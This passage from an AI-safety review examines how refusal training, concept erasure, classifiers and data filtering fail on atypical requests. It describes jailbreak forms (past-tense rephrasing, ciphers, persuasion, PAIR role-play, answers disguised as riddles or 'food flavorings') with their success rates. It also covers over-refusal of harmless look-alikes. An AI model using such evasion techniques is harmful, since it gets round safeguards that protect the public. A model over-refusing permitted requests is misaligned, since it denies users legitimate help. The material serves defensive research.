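The judge's scores were least accurate for obfuscated prompts, but the rows for those prompts also use artificial words, which were associated with larger gaps even for standard prompts. No two rows differ only in the kind of prompt, so we can't tell from the table how much obfuscation contributed. The correction roughly halved the gap in every row. But Xu and colleagues fitted it to a mixture of all three kinds of prompt, and they point out that this result doesn't show whether a correction fitted only to standard prompts would work for the other two kinds.

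### Is the altered case still harmful, and can the judge tell?

An altered prompt is useful only if it still belongs to the concept. A poem can become so vague that it no longer asks for anything dangerous, and a model that answers it has done nothing wrong. SoftHateBench shows how much this can matter. Su and colleagues turned each hostile post into an argument that leaves its conclusion unstated. They then made two vaguer versions, one with a coded reference to the target group and one with disclaimers and insinuation. They ran 12 moderation systems on all the versions, and three annotators checked a sample of 500 cases in each altered version:

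| Version | Flagged as hate | Valid according to annotators | Highest possible rate for valid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | not checked | |
| Unstated conclusion | 43.5% | 85.0% | 51% |
| Coded group | 32.9% | 76.0% | 43% |
| Insinuation | 21.2% | 64.0% | 33% |

Detection fell steeply, but so did the share of valid cases, meaning those that people still found clearly hateful. More than a third of the vaguest cases were invalid, so a system could be right to let them pass. The last column is calculated on the assumption most favorable to the systems, that they flagged only valid cases. Detection still falls from 77% to at most 33%, so invalid cases can't explain the whole drop. The main results don't include harmless arguments in the same style, so they don't show which systems detect hostility and which flag almost any text about a minority.

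HateCheck had far fewer doubtful cases. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the test cases, and the researchers removed the rest. But strict checking can remove atypical cases along with borderline ones. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A reasonable compromise is to keep the disputed cases and report them separately.

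Annotators should see the altered prompts without the originals, mixed with harmless prompts in the same style, and describe the request in each. If they see the original first, they will find its meaning in the altered version even when a reader who hadn't seen the original could not.

The automatic judge that scores the model's answers also makes errors, and its error rate may depend on the form of the request. Suppose that 20% of answers are harmful for both plain and poetic requests. If the judge misses 5% of the harmful answers to plain requests and 40% of those to poetic ones, the measured rates will be 19% and 12%, and the model will wrongly appear safer on poetic requests. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions in every stratum.

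The tester knows the plain version of each altered prompt and can give it to the judge. An experiment by Su and colleagues suggests that this would help. When they added the argument's unstated premise to the vaguest texts, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. But such a premise can be openly hostile, so the model may have reacted only to the added sentence. A judge that sees the plain version could similarly call an answer harmful because the request was harmful.

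### From test results to real-world rates

A test with many atypical cases gives a misleading average, because it makes them look more common than they are. If testers know how common each stratum is in real use, they can correct for this:

real-world rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

The corrected failure rate is the sum of *w* · *r* over the strata, where *w* is a stratum's share of real requests and *r* is its failure rate in the test. Suppose a model fails on 7 of 700 typical prompts and 60 of 300 atypical ones. Its failure rate across all 1,000 prompts is 6.7%. If only 2% of real requests are atypical, the corrected rate is 0.98 · 1% + 0.02 · 20% ≈ 1.4%.

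In this example, including extra atypical cases does not make the corrected rate less precise. Its standard error is about 0.37 percentage points, the same as for 1,000 random prompts. But the random test would contain about 20 atypical prompts instead of 300, so it would provide much less information about them.

The weights have to come from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Testing with prompts that had previously caused failures did so only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Difficult prompts can reveal weaknesses, but on their own they don't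 reliably predict real-world rates.

The study sampled traffic at random and set out to detect failure rates as low as about three in 100,000 conversations, so it could easily miss rarer failures. Its estimates for more common failures can also be wrong. In one case, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the real environment. The sample also left out traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, where unusual requests may be more common.

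These weights don't apply to attackers, who choose what they send, so an evaluation should also report the failure rate of the worst stratum.

### Does typicality itself predict survival?

None of the studies discussed so far rates how typical each test case is and checks whether that rating predicts which cases get through. They compare groups, such as names with descriptions or prose with verse. The evidence that atypical instances survive more often is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. Pizza survived the erasure of "food", and well-known facts survived unlearning better than obscure ones.

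A direct test would be fairly cheap, at least for image generators:

1. Researchers choose several categories with many members, such as vehicles, and ask people two questions about each member: whether it belongs and how good an example it is. They set aside members whose membership people dispute, so that borderline cases don't count as atypical.
2. They measure typicality for the model too. One measure is the probability that a language model gives to the member when it completes a sentence about the category. Another is the distance between the member and the calibration set in the activations of the model they will edit.
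3. They keep only members that the unedited model draws reliably. Otherwise, a sledge that the model could never draw would look like a successful erasure.
4. They erase the category three times from fresh copies of the model, using typical members, atypical members and a random mixture as the calibration set.
5. They ask for members that were not in the calibration set, in plain words, and relate survival to human typicality, distance in the model and how often the member's name appears in training data.

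The comparison between the three calibration sets matters most. If erasing with sledges and unicycles leaves cars in place, then survival depends on distance from the calibration set, and typical members usually disappear only because developers usually calibrate on them. If cars disappear with all three sets, typical members are inherently easier to remove. Including each name's frequency in the analysis would show whether typicality matters beyond how common the word is.

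Testers should choose new cases by measuring activations if distance in the model's activations predicts survival much better than human ratings do. If human ratings predict it just as well, asking people for strange examples would be enough. The same design would work for refusal, with requests in place of vehicles, but the ratings would need more care because people disagree more about what counts as harmful.

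## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

Once testers find a form of request that gets through, developers can add examples of it to the calibration set. This often works for that form, but it is less clear whether it helps with forms testers haven't found yet. Adding the examples can also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Adding the missing cases

The past tense provided an early test of this remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rephrased each of 100 harmful requests in up to 20 ways. For 74% of them, at least one past-tense version got a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not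 learn to refuse everything:

| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense attacks that worked | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

All four retrained models learned from the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations differed, from roughly 19,000 in the 2% mix to 900 in the 30% mix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off.

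The gain extended to new requests in the past tense, but the study did not test other forms. Future-tense versions, for example, had worked for 25% of requests before the retraining, and the study gives no figure for afterwards. In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to repeat its harmful answers to successful attacks. The improvement did not reliably carry over from text to code.

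More typical examples don't reliably help either. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse either 800 or 5,000 plain harmful requests. With the larger set, the attack success rate fell from 66% to 50% for requests in the past tense, but rose from 50% to 58% for requests in cipher and from 84% to 92% for requests with a persuasive argument. The larger set also had a higher proportion of harmless examples, which may explain the increases.

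Covering other languages seems to take less extra data than covering other tenses. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals learned in English largely carried over to other European languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If they are right, developers should first add the forms whose activations are furthest from those of the calibration set. But adding variety doesn't always work, since training Hopkins and colleagues' detectors on more kinds of lie didn't help them catch new kinds.

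### Why a wider boundary catches harmless requests

Unusual harmful requests and harmless look-alikes often get similar scores from a detector, so a threshold that catches more of the first also catches more of the second. Here is an invented example in which the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

| Group | Average score | Flagged above 3.5 | Flagged above 2 |
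|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful requests | 5 | 93% | 99.9% |
| Atypical harmful requests | 2.5 | 16% | 69% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 2 | 7% | 50% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 0 | 0.02% | 2.3% |

Lowering the detector's threshold from 3.5 to 2 catches about four times as many atypical harmful requests, but it also causes the detector to flag half of the look-alikes. The same tradeoff occurs in a model that learns to refuse more readily, although the model has no explicit threshold to adjust.

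The lower threshold would flag far fewer look-alikes if the model were better at telling them apart from atypical harmful requests. For example, if training on look-alikes lowered their average score from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would flag only 7% of them and still catch 69% of the atypical harmful requests.

Something as simple as the wording of the training answers can affect this. A typical answer in a refusal dataset has two parts, a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" and a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied these parts and fine-tuned models on 256 safety examples along with 1,024 ordinary ones. The harmless look-alikes in the table are from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, and the harmful requests are from two other benchmarks. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B:

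| Training answers | Look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Kim and Kim's explanation is that the stock phrase teaches the model to rely on superficial cues. If every request containing "blow up" gets the same apology, the model can learn to apologise whenever it encounters those words, even when the user wants to blow up a balloon. A specific reason gives the model more information about what was wrong with the request.

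On four benchmarks that include disguised requests, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on the full answers. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose slightly on one benchmark, from 0% to 6% on Mistral 7B. But false refusals fell by about half on both models, so some of the false refusals that refusal training usually causes appear to be avoidable.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

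Concept erasure has a similar cost. An erasure that removes "kitten" along with "cat" may also damage "tiger". Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to measure both effects in Stable Diffusion. They erased a concept, then asked for it by name, for synonyms and for similar things that the model should still be able to draw. CLIP checked the pictures. These are the averages for ten objects:

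| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE hardly affected similar objects but left most of the synonyms in place. Receler removed most of the synonyms, but its accuracy on similar objects was about 20 points below the unedited model's. ESD reduced that accuracy about as much as Receler did and left more than twice as many synonyms, so a method can damage similar objects without removing synonyms thoroughly.

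The damage was worse when the concepts were closer together. In a test with groups such as goldfish, guppies and koi, the unedited model drew the neighbours correctly 92.1% of the time. This fell to 36.7% after erasure with Receler and 66.9% with MACE. MACE left only slightly more synonyms than Receler, 28.2% compared with 20.4%. For artists with similar styles, Receler reduced accuracy from 69.0% to 22.8%.

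Methods with several targets, such as Cai and colleagues' prototypes or cluster-based steering, might do less damage because they can cover separate parts of a concept without removing everything in between. EraseBench did not test these methods.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Developers can also teach a model the rule behind the examples. A rule against helping people make weapons applies to verse as much as to prose, provided that the model works out what the verse is asking for. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models in this way:

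1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. They remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a second model that has access to the policy scoring the answers.

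In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, identifies the trick, checks the policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o, and that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations.

Past-tense requests were an exception. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, plain harmful requests succeeded 2% of the time and past-tense versions 78%, again with up to 20 attempts. The past-tense rate was 50% under a stricter judge, and many of the answers were less specific than those from other models. Summaries of the model's reasoning often included an acknowledgement that a request might be harmful, but the model then answered it as a question about history.

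Wang and colleagues compared reasoning with ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful requests. They had GPT-4o reason step by step under written guidelines, which told it to reflect on its reasoning, score how safe it was and base its final answer on that score. They kept only reasoning that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then trained Llama 3.1 on it without the guidelines in the prompt. These are the attack success rates:

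| Form of request | 8B, refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates from the internet | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive argument | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The training requests were plain, so the gain extended to forms that were not in training. It was smallest for persuasion and the past tense, where a request most resembles a legitimate one, so working out what the request literally asks for may not be enough.

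The researchers argue that models trained on plain refusals already have the knowledge they need but don't use it consistently. When they sampled up to 128 answers to each attack, attack success rates fell sharply, apparently because they counted an attack as blocked if even one answer was safe. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would block 99.9% of attacks under that rule.

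A written rule is easy to extend. Wang and colleagues also used PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. It succeeded against the larger reasoning model 58% of the time, usually by inventing a role or a scenario. After the researchers added a guideline about roles to the prompt, the rate fell to 4%. The same guideline lowered the rate for the refusal-trained model only from 94% to 84%. But the researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so developers still have to discover an unusual form before they can write a rule for it. The method in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) has the same limitation because it derives its guidelines from a model's observed errors.

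Remedies other than reasoning also generalise to new forms. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Wang and colleagues' method lowered the success rate of persuasive requests from 32% to 26%, while two methods that retrain the model's internal activations lowered it to 4% and 2%.

The main drawback is delay, because the model has to write its reasoning before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that putting the full policy in every prompt would add more delay, and that the model might overlook the part that applies. Wang and colleagues found no loss of ability in coding, maths or tool use, but those tests don't measure whether the model more often refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

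### Filters trained on varied examples

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are filters around a model that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues trained the first generation as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. Buying restricted chemicals is harmful, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
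2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category.
3. Programs translated and paraphrased these examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them and combined several such changes.
4. The researchers fine-tuned one classifier to check requests and another to check answers while the model writes them, so that it can stop an answer partway through.

The best evidence so far that varied training data can help with forms developers did not add comes from a test by Sharma and colleagues. They prepared 5,681 attacks on chemical-weapons questions, using techniques and transformations that were absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Training on more kinds of transformation generally improved the results. The test may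 be somewhat easy, though, because all the attacks were built around the same ten questions and the researchers set the thresholds partly on their jailbreak data.

Including harmless categories in the constitution improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to tell harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry and could use stricter thresholds without blocking ordinary users. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version, which had a much longer list of harmless categories among other changes, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points but made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

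The first-generation filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. A chemist who routinely asks graduate-level questions would be blocked far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so part of the problem is the smaller classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

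Further testing exposed a weakness in checking answers separately from requests. Attackers told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings" or writing in riddles. Such an answer can look harmless when it is checked without the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and the answer together. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and in the final version this first stage is a probe on Claude's own activations. Human testers tried to break each system. A serious weakness in the table is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

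| System | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with probe | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving is the clearest improvement. The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic.

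In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic describes a larger drop of 87% (from 0.38% to 0.05%), but the older 0.38% figure came from filters with a different constitution and different thresholds.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears from the table. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system were no more robust than the separate filters, they would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. However, no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

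The probe in the final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which clears about 99% of that traffic. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold without annoying many users. This should help with unusual requests, because the stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe passes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

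Google uses a similar design for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that passes uncertain cases to a language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews such systems, the probe passes along about 8% of traffic, and the combination is more accurate than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was getting a probe to work on long inputs as well as short ones. A request can therefore also be atypical because of its length, even if its wording is ordinary.

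### Keeping harmful material out of the training data

A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen can't explain it in verse or Latvian. Filtering the training data should therefore protect against unusual wording better than teaching the model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

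The filter used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier for a closer check. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had no answer options to compare, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as other safeguards withstood. By contrast, the unlearned models in *SHRED* recovered much of their knowledge after training on a tenth of it.

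But the filter has a calibration set too, because its list of terms came from the WMDP forget set for biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to get a closer check. Those documents could include a forum post that describes a dangerous procedure in slang, or a paper in a language that the list doesn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP questions, which are based on the same papers as the forget set. Good scores are therefore strong evidence that the filter removed typical material, but weak evidence that it removed documents with unusual vocabulary.

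A broader keyword list would catch more of these documents but also remove more harmless science. The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main training set. It removed 9.4% from a smaller set used late in training, but adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it classified almost half of the keyword matches as harmless. Filtering takes less than 1% of the compute used for training, but a developer who later finds a gap in the list would have to retrain the model to get the same protection.

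Filtering also can't stop a model from using harmful information that a user supplies or it finds on the web. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects, largely prevented this. None of the defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.
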